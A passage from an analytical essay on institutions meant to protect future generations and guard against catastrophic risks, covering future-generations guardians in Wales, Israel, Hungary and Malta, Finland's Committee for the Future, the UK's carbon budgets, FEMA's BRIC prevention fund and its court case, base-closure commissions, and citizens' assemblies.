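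Malta's guardian shows that an office can have a grand title and do little. It is a five-person commission with a duty to promote sustainable development across national policy and lawmaking. All its members resigned in April 2015 because they lacked the resources to do the job, and the government didn't replace them until December 2016. The only specific project in its current plans is to help create "healthy, secure and playful spaces" in three cities.

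### Which guardians last?

*Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) compares eight independent guardians for future generations to find out which designs survive. They were the Israeli, Welsh and Maltese offices, Hungary's original ombudsman and its weaker successor, a Canadian environment commissioner, Britain's Sustainable Development Commission and a French council. Governments or parliaments had dismantled four of the eight.

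Rose gave each guardian up to 21 points for its formal powers: ten for its tools, such as publicity, advice, audits and vetoes, five for the stages of policymaking it can reach, three for its access to parliament, government and the courts, and three for the strength of its legal basis. Hungary's ombudsman scored 19, Israel's commissioner 15, Hungary's deputy commissioner 13, Wales's commissioner 12 and France's council 6. The British and Maltese bodies tied near the bottom.

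The two strongest guardians and the weakest no longer exist, while most of those in between have survived. Rose concludes that guardians are most likely to last when they are neither too strong nor too weak, have a firm basis in law, and depend partly on politicians but are not controlled by them.

With eight cases, chance could easily produce part of this pattern. If strength made no difference and four of the eight disappeared, both of the two strongest would be among them 21% of the time. Britain's commission and Malta's guardian had the same score, yet only Malta's survives. Hungary's deputy commissioner is an odd survivor to count, since Orbán's majority created the post as a downgrade. A government's tolerance of an office it has already weakened is little evidence that medium strength protects a guardian. Without that case, the argument that medium strength helps an office survive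 rests mainly on Wales and Canada.

The index also measures what a guardian is allowed to do, not what it achieves. A right to run publicity campaigns earns one point, the same as a power to delay bills. It leaves out staff and money because Rose couldn't compare them fairly across countries. Rose also wrote the atlas's descriptions of the five bodies, so much of the evidence in this field depends on one researcher's judgements.

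Political change may matter more than design. All four guardians disappeared around the time of a change of government. The Welsh office did not face one in its first ten years, because Labour led the Welsh government throughout. Two people interviewed for *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, named the Welsh election of May 2026 as a possible turning point. The office was still operating that July, when Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) gave 2030 as the end of commissioner Derek Walker's term.

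### Would short-sighted politicians create a strong guardian?

The philosophers Michael Kates and Karsten Jensen doubted that anyone would ever set up an effective guardian. Their argument, which Rose calls the bootstrap objection, runs as follows:

1. Democracies need a guardian because their politicians neglect the future.
2. A strong guardian would make that neglect harder.
3. Politicians who neglect the future have no reason to make it harder for themselves.
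4. Therefore, they won't create a strong guardian.

Kates allowed for an exception if a country first changed the incentives politicians face. His example was abolishing the filibuster in the US Senate.

Rose tested the objection on the guardians in Israel, Hungary and Wales, the three that had a basis in ordinary law and at least one power that officials couldn't ignore. If Kates and Jensen are right, strong guardians should appear only in unusually favourable conditions. Rose looked for five: few parties sharing power, institutions that change easily, good economic growth, low unemployment, and a public that cares about things like environmental protection. Wales had four when it created its commissioner. Hungary had one and Israel had none, although both had stronger guardians than Wales.

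So the objection does not always hold, though it may hold in most cases. Three strong guardians in three decades is very few, and nobody knows how many proposals failed. In Hungary, two attempts failed before the third succeeded.

The third premise is also weaker than it seems. A guardian causes politicians very little trouble until years after parliament creates it, when it delays a bill or criticises a budget. By then someone else may be in power, so a politician who cares only about the next election could find creating a strong guardian quite attractive. In Israel, a single member from a small party championed the idea, and the Knesset gave it broad support during an economic slump.

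### Would a strong one survive?

That reasoning makes the second objection more serious. Several scholars argue that a guardian with real power will eventually obstruct elected politicians, who will then remove it. Israel fits this account well. Hungary mostly does too, though Orbán's government was rewriting the whole constitution at the time and changed many offices besides the ombudsman.

Two of the three strong guardians are gone, compared with two of the five weaker ones. The two rates would be nearly equal if one more weak guardian closed. The weak ones also had conflicts. The president of the French council resigned in protest at the government's decision to test nuclear weapons, and nobody filled the post again. Britain's commission closed after a change of government, partly to save money. Having little power didn't protect either body, and a body that does little for anyone may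 have few defenders when a government wants to cut spending.

Scholars have suggested ways to make guardians last longer, including constitutional protection and support from several parties. Hungary's ombudsman had both, since its work rested partly on a constitutional right to a healthy environment and its law passed almost unanimously. But requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament for changes doesn't protect an office from a government that holds two-thirds of the seats. A basis in ordinary law seems to be a minimum, since only the British and French bodies, of the eight, lacked one.

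### Who chose the guardian?

Elected politicians can also object to a guardian on democratic grounds. Voters can't remove the guardian, and future people can neither appoint one nor complain that it has misunderstood them. Future people will presumably disagree with each other as much as people do now, so a guardian that claims to speak for them could just be giving its own opinions extra authority.

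This is a strong argument against giving a guardian the final say, but none of these offices has had that power. Even Shoham could only delay the Knesset. He also tried to avoid deciding what future people would want, and opposed decisions that would greatly narrow their choices.

The objection is weaker for catastrophic risks than for most of what guardians do. People a century from now may disagree about motorways or the arts, but hardly any of them would want to live with the aftermath of a nuclear war, so a guardian can argue for preventing one with few assumptions about their preferences. How much people alive today should give up to prevent it is still a political question.

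The political scientist Graham Smith wants guardians to involve the public more. As Rose describes his proposal, randomly selected groups of citizens would discuss issues as part of the office's regular work. Politicians would then find it harder to dismiss the guardian as one unelected expert, and more people might defend the office if a government tried to close it.

Wales comes closest to testing this. Before passing its Act, it held a national conversation that involved almost 7,000 people, according to *A decade on, six things the world can learn from Wales* (MacKillop, 2025). One person Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed called the result "a people's act" and thought it would be difficult to reverse. But some local officials told MacKillop's team that the conversation hadn't involved them enough, and a decade later few members of the public had heard of the Act.

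Hungary's office also began with a long public campaign, but that didn't save it. Neither case fairly tests Smith's idea, because consulting people before creating an office is different from giving them a regular part in its work.

Such offices appear to be popular in surveys. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a six-country poll in which support was above 75%. But as with disaster prevention, people can approve of such an office in a survey without caring when a government drops it.

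### What changed in Wales

The Welsh commissioner's best-known success is the 2019 cancellation of a planned £1.4 billion motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued that the road was incompatible with the Act on environmental, financial and social grounds, and that public transport was a better use of the money. According to Averchenkova and colleagues, the first minister publicly confirmed that the Act had been instrumental in the decision. Welsh transport policy has since stopped treating new roads as the default.

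Opponents could have made the same points about cost and pollution without a commissioner, so it's hard to say how much difference Howe made. But even a small effect could have offset the cost of her office, which is about £2 million a year, or £14 million over a seven-year term. If she raised the chance of cancellation by one percentage point, she reduced expected public spending by the same £14 million. That is a real saving only if the road would have been worth less than it cost, which its supporters disputed.

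Audit Wales' *No time to lose* examined how public bodies had applied the Act over five years in areas such as housing, health and climate. The auditor general, Adrian Crompton, found real changes in planning and everyday practice, but concluded that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration.

Ten months later, the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by members of the Welsh parliament, reached much the same conclusion. Most witnesses thought the commissioner was good value for money, but several, including Howe, said it was hard to prove that the Act had caused any particular decision. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the Act's seven goals.

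The office's own statistics mostly describe its activity, so they can't settle what it has achieved. In 2024–25 it gave advice 540 times and ran 39 training sessions and events. All 2,400 participants reported knowing more afterwards, but that doesn't show whether any of them then made a different decision. More usefully, Rose and Hoffmann report that the commissioner's advice led directly to tougher requirements on how health bodies plan for prevention.

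The Act would need to succeed at prevention to be a good model for catastrophic risk, and its results there are discouraging. It makes prevention one of five "ways of working" that public bodies must follow. Yet the commissioner's 2025 report found that the health service had cut money for preventive measures as demand for urgent care grew, and called this "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. Crompton recommended that the Welsh government do more to encourage and protect preventive spending. The government rejected the recommendation, and the Senedd committee asked its successor to reconsider it.

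If a legal duty and a full-time commissioner can't protect spending on common diseases, which harm people every year, they would probably struggle to protect spending on a disaster that may never happen.

One problem is that the duties are vague. MacKillop and colleagues interviewed 32 people who helped carry out the Act between 2018 and 2021, and found that many had trouble turning its principles into practical steps. Mick Antoniw, a former Welsh minister who sat on the Senedd committee, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. Such duties are much harder to check than the target Congress set for asteroids.

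The commissioner also has trouble paying for formal reviews of public bodies, the office's strongest tool, because an accounting problem prevents the office from saving money for them from one year to the next. Howe used the power only twice in seven years. The Senedd committee wants the government to fix this, and to consider letting the parliament appoint and fund the commissioner.

It also wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges against public bodies. Of all the guardians Rose studied, only Hungary's ombudsman had that power. This would raise the Welsh score to about 14, close to Israel's 15. The reform might make the Act more effective, but the office would also become more like the two that politicians dismantled.

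### What the Finnish committee influences

Finland's Committee for the Future has avoided this problem by staying out of ordinary lawmaking. It has 17 of parliament's 200 members. Once each parliamentary term, the government presents a report on a long-term subject, and the committee writes parliament's response. The committee also chooses its own subjects and assesses new technologies. If parliament adopts a resolution the committee drafted, the government must report every year on what it has done in response.

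Rose and Hoffmann describe the committee's influence on particular laws as indirect and weak. Its reports are good and ministries sometimes use them, but they have few readers. Parliament's response usually comes late in the term, so it affects the current government only briefly. The committee seeks agreement between parties and rarely proposes anything specific that challenges ministers.

The committee also has trouble attracting attention inside parliament. According to Anderson's summary in *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations*, former vice-chair Oras Tynkkynen wrote that ambitious members often didn't consider the committee important enough to spend time on, and that it had less influence because it didn't examine bills. However, two people who later became prime minister had served on it for a long time. What they learned there may have affected how they governed, but nobody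 has shown that it did.

Anderson asks whether institutions that depend on cross-party agreement have to avoid many of the most important questions. The Finnish record suggests they often do. If a committee never blocks anything, governments have no reason to abolish it but also no strong reason to listen to it.

The main achievement of Finland's Committee for the Future may be supporting long-term planning elsewhere in government. Finnish ministries now aim to publish assessments of their future problems about six months before an election, so that parties can use them in their programmes. Senior officials then list the issues the next government will face, in time for the coalition talks. This timing is sensible because those talks settle much of the government's agenda for the next four years, and the process takes up almost none of parliament's time.

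Many other parliaments have copied the idea of a committee. Averchenkova and colleagues count 19 parliamentary bodies for the future, including the Israeli and Hungarian offices, and 15 were still active in 2026. Chile's committee helped bring about a new science ministry in 2018. Argentina and Brazil lost their committees, neither of which had much power, after a change in the majority or in the main sponsor's position. Finland's committee may have lasted partly because coalitions usually govern the country.

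The movement has also reached international bodies. Since 2024 the European Union has had a commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, who belongs to the EU's executive and so isn't an independent guardian. The UN adopted its Declaration on Future Generations the same year. The Welsh commissioner's team helped shape the declaration, which gives nobody the power to enforce it. The EU commissioner's role and the declaration are both too new to have a record comparable to those of Wales or Finland, and the useful test will be whether either changes a law or budget.

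### How much of the work concerns catastrophes?

Rose and Hoffmann list the subjects each body has worked on but not the time spent on them, so the share that went to catastrophic risk is uncertain. The subjects suggest that it was small:

| Body | Main subjects | Work closest to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Coastline, pensions, education, preventive medicine | Air pollution, drinking water |
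| Hungary | Pollution, planning, nature conservation | Climate change, agricultural gene databases |
| Wales | Climate and nature, health, culture, the economy | Climate change, food resilience |
| Malta | Cities, inclusion, public spaces | None in its current plans |
| Finland | Technology, education, democracy, welfare | AI, genetic engineering |

Catastrophic risk has been a large part of the Hungarian and Welsh offices' work if all climate work counts, but a very small part if only sudden and severe warming counts, as in the US law.

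Future Generations Cymru's *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) opens with climate, nature and inequality. Its 50 recommendations include targets for nature, a real living wage and a national plan for food resilience, according to Wrexham Council. The food plan might well help after a global disaster, whatever its purpose. The Welsh commissioner's strategy lists AI as one focus of its mission on the economy.

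Finland's committee, the clearest exception, has published reports on AI, humanoid robots and genetic engineering, and it assesses emerging technologies as part of its regular duties. International meetings of such committees in 2023 and 2025 also focused on AI and digital technology. This work covers the benefits and ordinary effects of technology as well as its dangers, so only some of it is about catastrophes.

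The mandates explain much of the neglect. The first four bodies in Rose's study date from 1993, a year after the UN's environmental summit in Rio de Janeiro, and many later ones adopted the language of sustainable development. Israel's law excluded foreign and security policy, which ruled out most work on nuclear war. Hungary's covered only the environment, and Wales doesn't control its own defence.

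Complaints also pulled the Hungarian office towards local problems. People living near a noisy factory could ask the ombudsman to investigate it, and he did. An office that relies on complaints, like a legislature that does the same, will tend to miss threats that haven't harmed anyone yet, even if the law requires it to consider the distant future. To be useful against catastrophes, it would need a mandate that names them and enough expert staff to look for dangers that no one has reported.

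## Can binding rules protect time and money for rare threats?

Most offices for future generations can only advise, and governments have closed several that could do more. A legislature can also protect prevention by requiring certain actions of itself and its successors, for example spending a set sum, answering a report or meeting a target. A later majority can repeal an ordinary law, so these rules work mainly by delaying neglect or making it easier for others to notice.

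| Rule | What it requires | How a later majority can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved fund | Spending a sum or share on one purpose | Take the money in a new budget law |
| Compulsory debate or reply | Answering a report by a date | Hold a short debate or send an empty reply |
| Target with an independent monitor | Reaching a measured result | Weaken or repeal the target while the monitor objects |
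| Package vote | Accepting or rejecting a whole list | Reject the list, or never allow another one |

Legislators are tempted to spend reserved money on other things. In 2010 Congress created the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which was meant to reach $2 billion a year without a new decision each year. Two years later, Congress took about $6 billion of the fund's future money, partly to avoid a cut in the fees Medicare pays doctors.

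Constitutional rules are harder to change than ordinary laws. Fewer than ten national constitutions mentioned future generations before the late 1960s, but more than half did by 2021, according to Averchenkova and colleagues. Many of these mentions are only symbolic. Limits on public debt are more specific, but politicians can still loosen them with enough votes. Changing Germany's constitutional "debt brake" requires a two-thirds majority. In March 2025 the outgoing parliament reached that majority and loosened the limit for defence and infrastructure, just before newly elected members who might have blocked the change took their seats.

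Binding rules also face a democratic objection, which Thomas Jefferson raised in 1789 when he asked whether one generation has the right to bind another. A rule that nobody can change also preserves any mistakes in it. If a legislature had permanently divided its catastrophic-risk budget in 2000, it would probably have given nothing to AI.

### Five-year limits on emissions

The UK's Climate Change Act is the best-known target with an independent monitor. The House of Commons gave it final approval in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. It set a target for 2050 and requires a series of carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's total greenhouse gas emissions over five years:

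1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a limit.
2. The government proposes a limit about 12 years before the period starts. If it departs from the advice, it has to publish its reasons.
3. Both houses of Parliament vote on the limit.
4. Ministers prepare policies to meet it and report them to Parliament.
5. The committee reports on progress every June, and the government must reply by mid-October.

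Five years is long enough that one cold winter won't break a budget, and every period overlaps with at least part of a parliament. The 12-year gap gives businesses time to plan, but it also means that the ministers who set a limit will rarely be in office when it applies, so they risk little politically by setting an ambitious one.

The UK has met the first three budgets:

| Period | Limit (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Counted emissions |
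|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 3,018 | 2,982 |
| 2013–17 | 2,782 | 2,398 |
| 2018–22 | 2,544 | 2,153 |

That doesn't show that the Act caused the cuts. The recession after 2008 helped the UK meet its first carbon budget, and the pandemic reduced emissions during the third. Much of the fall came from power stations burning less coal, which the government had encouraged with an extra tax on carbon from 2013. The economist Marion Leroutier estimated that the tax reduced the power sector's emissions by 20–26% a year on average between 2013 and 2017. A separate law created the tax, though the carbon budgets gave ministers a reason to want it.

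The evidence of an effect on politics is more direct but depends heavily on what people say about the Act. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan interviewed about 30 policymakers and other experts, who mostly thought the Act had made climate policy more predictable and helped keep the parties in agreement. In a related study of parliamentary debates, they found that members of different parties cited the committee as a trusted source, often to argue for stronger policy. People who work on climate policy may be inclined to think well of its main law, but the citations in debates don't have that problem.

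The Act hasn't necessarily made Parliament spend more time on climate change. In June 2019 the Commons raised the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero after about 90 minutes of debate, without a recorded vote. Members could make such a large decision quickly because the committee had already done the analysis. This may be the Act's most useful feature for a legislature with little time, although the short debate also left members little chance to discuss what the target would cost.

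Courts have enforced the Climate Change Act's duty to plan. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets unlawful, and ministers had to produce new ones. But courts can't stop Parliament from repealing the Act, which would take only a simple majority. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised that her party would repeal it.

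### Risks without a yearly figure

The Climate Change Act also covers adaptation, meaning preparation for floods, heat and other effects of warming, but it sets no equivalent of a carbon budget for it. The government must assess these risks every five years and publish a programme for dealing with them, and the same committee checks the results. In 2025 the committee didn't rate the delivery of a single adaptation outcome as good. Other differences between adaptation and emissions policy could explain some of this, but the result suggests that a respected monitor isn't enough without a clear target, such as a yearly figure.

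Independent advice, fixed dates and a duty to reply would be easy to apply to other catastrophic risks. The American law on catastrophic risk has some fixed dates, but no independent body that reports every year on whether officials met them.

Other laws could follow the asteroid mandate and set targets for what a government can do instead of how likely a disaster is. A law might require the government to inspect every high-security laboratory each year, hold a national exercise every three years, or be able to produce a new vaccine within a certain number of days.

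Such a target can also lead officials to prepare for the wrong threat. Before 2020 the UK could have met a demanding target for influenza drugs and still been unready for a coronavirus. The monitor would therefore need the power to recommend new measures as knowledge changes, but that would also make it easier for ministers to argue for weaker ones. For nuclear war, the most important steps may be secret or depend on other countries, and a public target would capture little of the danger.

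### Six per cent for prevention

The United States has tried a reserved fund for ordinary disasters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025*, a 2018 law lets the president set aside money for prevention after each major disaster, equal to 6% of what the government expects to pay in certain disaster grants. FEMA used this money for a programme called Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), and a 2021 infrastructure law added $200 million a year for 2022 to 2026.

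The formula funds prevention through relief, which voters reward, so spending on prevention can grow after a bad year without a separate vote. States and communities then compete for FEMA grants for projects such as flood protection in Crisfield, Maryland.

Demand was much greater than supply. These figures come from Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026):

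| Budget year | Available | Requested | Chosen projects | Formally committed by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $500 million | $3.1 billion | $487 million | $251 million |
| 2021 | $1.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $987 million | $364 million |
| 2022 | $2.3 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $359 million |
| 2023 | $1.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $991 million | $39 million |

FEMA had chosen $4.6 billion of projects but had committed only about $1 billion to them. It commits money only when it signs a grant agreement with the recipient, and communities may need months or years to get permits first. Payment was slow even after that. By March 2025 FEMA had paid out $62 million and closed 37 projects, according to a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), summarised in Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal*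 (2026). A new administration can easily cancel a large unspent balance, and few communities had a finished project to defend.

### The cancellation and the court case

On 2 April 2025 Cameron Hamilton, then running FEMA, ordered staff to cancel the next round of grants and not to fund projects the agency had chosen but not yet awarded. FEMA announced two days later that it was ending the programme. It planned to return about $882 million from the infrastructure law to the Treasury and move the rest to its main disaster fund. The balance for prevention fell from $4.864 billion in March to $784 million in July, according to the Congressional Research Service.

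Twenty states sued that month. The government replied that it hadn't ended the programme. In August a court temporarily stopped the government from spending the money on anything else, and FEMA put the money back.

The federal judge Richard Stearns (2025), in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment*, ruled for the states in December. He relied on several laws:

- A 2006 law bars FEMA from substantially reducing its functions, which include preventing disaster damage, unless Congress allows it.
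- The 2024 spending act forbids officials from moving money within an account to increase or decrease grant programmes. FEMA was planning to move prevention money to relief.
- The main disaster law guarantees each state a minimum amount of prevention money, and the infrastructure law requires FEMA to offer $200 million each year.

FEMA still didn't reopen applications. In *Order to Enforce the Court’s Summary Judgment Order*, Stearns (2026) acknowledged that the agency had taken some steps but gave it 21 days to reopen applications. FEMA met that deadline on 25 March, offering $1 billion for two budget years, according to the Associated Press's *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program* (Aoun Angueira, 2026). Applications closed on 23 July. *Counties regroup after FEMA’s resiliency grant program resumes* (National Association of Counties, 2026) reported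 that by then, the nearly year-long gap in awards had left counties reassessing their stalled projects.

The ruling protected money that Congress or the president had already reserved. It doesn't require FEMA to fund any particular project, nor does it prevent the agency from replacing BRIC with another prevention programme. FEMA's reports up to April 2026 show no new money from the 6% formula since March 2025. Under the law, the president "is authorized to" set this money aside, which probably means that he can choose not to. The infrastructure law's yearly payments were due to end with the 2026 budget year. Unless Congress or the president adds money, the programme will have only its existing balance to spend, which was about $5.1 billion in spring 2026.

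The programme's future also depends on who runs FEMA. By June 2026 the president had nominated Hamilton to lead the agency permanently, according to *FEMA Review Council Report, Like President Trump, Is Out of Touch* (Udvardy, 2026).

Prevention money survived much better when Congress had assigned it to specific projects. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the only new funding that FEMA approved for reducing disaster damage was for projects that Congress had named individually, according to the Congressional Research Service. A September 2026 FEMA statement, *FEMA Approves Nearly $12 Million to Help Communities* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026), announced more than $10 million for such projects in Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, most of them to reduce flooding. So very detailed lawmaking protected prevention when a general power did not. This fits the earlier point about credit claiming, since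 each project has a place and a sponsor in Congress who will notice if the money doesn't arrive. But the sums are small, and few members would have a local reason to name a project to guard against engineered pathogens.

The BRIC rules would also exclude most work on unprecedented threats. A state was eligible only if it had had a major disaster declaration in the previous seven years, though COVID-19 made every state eligible. By law, FEMA can fund only cost-effective projects, and it generally asked applicants to compare a project's cost with the damage it would prevent, according to GAO. That test works for a flood wall but not for a project meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened. A reserve for unprecedented threats would need another test, such as review by an expert panel, and the law would have to say that the government "shall" set the money aside.

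### Letting a commission choose the bases

Members of Congress have sometimes given up control of detailed decisions because they couldn't trust themselves to make them well. By the 1980s the US had more military bases than it needed, and closing some would have saved money. But each base supported jobs in some member's district, and Congress had made closures so difficult that the Pentagon closed no major base between 1977 and 1988.

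Congress therefore created a commission in 1988, and a 1990 law set out the procedure for later rounds:

1. The defence secretary proposes a list of bases to close, using published criteria.
2. An independent commission holds hearings and can change the list.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list, and can send it back once for changes.
4. If the president accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution to block all of them within 45 days.

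The ban on amendments held the list together. If members could have removed individual bases, those with a base on the list could have agreed to save each other's, soon leaving few to close. With a single vote on the whole list, a member could fight hard for the local base, vote against the list and still lose. It was also important that the closures went ahead if Congress did nothing, whereas in most lawmaking delay protects the existing arrangement.

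Congress didn't block any of the five lists of military base closures between 1988 and 2005. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking that year's list. The first four rounds closed 97 major bases, and the Pentagon estimates that all five together save about $12 billion a year. But the cost of carrying out the 2005 round rose from an expected $21 billion to about $35 billion. Congress refused the Pentagon's requests for more rounds in the 2010s, so members gave up control only for as long as they wanted to.

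Attempts to copy the idea have done badly. In 2010 Congress created a board to limit the growth of Medicare spending, whose cuts would take effect unless Congress acted. No president ever appointed its members, and Congress abolished it in 2018. A commission to reorganise veterans' hospitals collapsed in 2022, when a group of senators said they wouldn't approve the nominees.

Base closures had advantages that those plans lacked. Most members agreed that the country had too many bases, military planners could compare them using known criteria, and the losses fell on a minority of districts, whereas Medicare cuts could affect older voters everywhere. Veterans' hospitals were more like bases, but a few senators could stop that commission before it had a list.

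A package vote might suit some work on catastrophic risk, such as deciding which dangerous laboratories to close or where to put stockpiles. It would take little floor time and stop members from moving the stockpiles to their own districts. It would be less useful for AI or nuclear weapons, where politicians disagree about what to do and how large the danger is. Closing bases also saved money, whereas most preventive measures cost money at first.

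### What citizens' assemblies can add

Legislators can also delegate some deliberation to people who don't face election. A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of residents who hear from experts, discuss a question over several days and make recommendations. The philosopher Tyler John proposes "futures assemblies" whose only job would be to represent future generations. He wants them to have many well-paid members serving short terms, so that they reflect the whole population and are hard for companies to corrupt. No national legislature has given such an assembly a permanent role, so the best evidence comes from temporary ones on climate change.

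Ireland's assembly had 99 members and spent two weekends on climate change in late 2017. It made 13 recommendations, and 80% of members said they were willing to pay higher taxes on high-emission activities. A special parliamentary committee then worked through the recommendations. In 2021 Ireland adopted its own five-year carbon budgets, although the British example and pressure from the EU probably mattered too.

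In France, 150 citizens began meeting in October 2019 and produced 149 proposals the following June. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without a filter", but he rejected some, and the government and parliament weakened others. Members later gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken account of their work.

Both groups recommended costly long-term policies, which is some evidence that voters can support such policies when they have time to study the subject. But 100 people who have spent several weekends with experts no longer resemble the rest of the electorate, so a politician can't infer from their agreement how everyone else will vote.

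An assembly's influence also depends heavily on what politicians must do with its recommendations. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent citizens' council has chosen subjects for assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. This guarantees the chosen subjects some of the parliament's time, but so far the council has mostly picked everyday matters such as care and housing.

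The political scientist Maija Setälä identifies a more basic limit. *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance* (Tasaki and Kameyama, 2024) summarises her argument that others may misrepresent future people's interests or neglect them. Discussion among many different people can correct a mistaken view of what future generations need, but it may do less to prevent neglect, because no participant will suffer if the group ignores those generations.

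### Speaking from the year 2060

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo tries to reduce this neglect through an approach he calls Future Design, which gives some participants the job of speaking for future people. In a laboratory experiment he and colleagues published in 2017, groups of three students chose between two ways of earning money. One paid the group 900 yen more but reduced what the next group could earn by 900 yen. The option that protected the next group was chosen by 28% of groups when all three members spoke for themselves, and by 60% when the researchers asked one member to represent later groups.

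Keishiro Hara, Saijo and colleagues later ran a test with residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan. They split about 20 people into four small groups to discuss the town's long-term plans. Two groups spoke as current residents, and two imagined that they were living in 2060. The groups then negotiated a shared list of priorities, and more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the "future" groups. Averchenkova and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people who imagine themselves in the future are more likely to support long-term policies.

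An increase from 28% to 60% is large for such a simple change. But each student gave up only about 300 yen, or less than $3, and the harm to the next group was certain and easy to understand. Participants may also have realised what the researchers hoped to see. The Yahaba exercise was very small, and its members didn't have to defend a tax rise to other voters. Neither study shows whether the effect lasts after people go home, or whether it would work on legislators whose parties tell them how to vote.

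Someone who imagines living in Yahaba in 2060 assumes that the town has survived until then. That person can complain about debts or leaking water pipes, but may find it much harder to speak for people who died in a pandemic in 2045 or were never born because of a nuclear war. An organiser could instead ask participants to imagine a future after a disaster, but the choice of disaster would then shape much of what they said.
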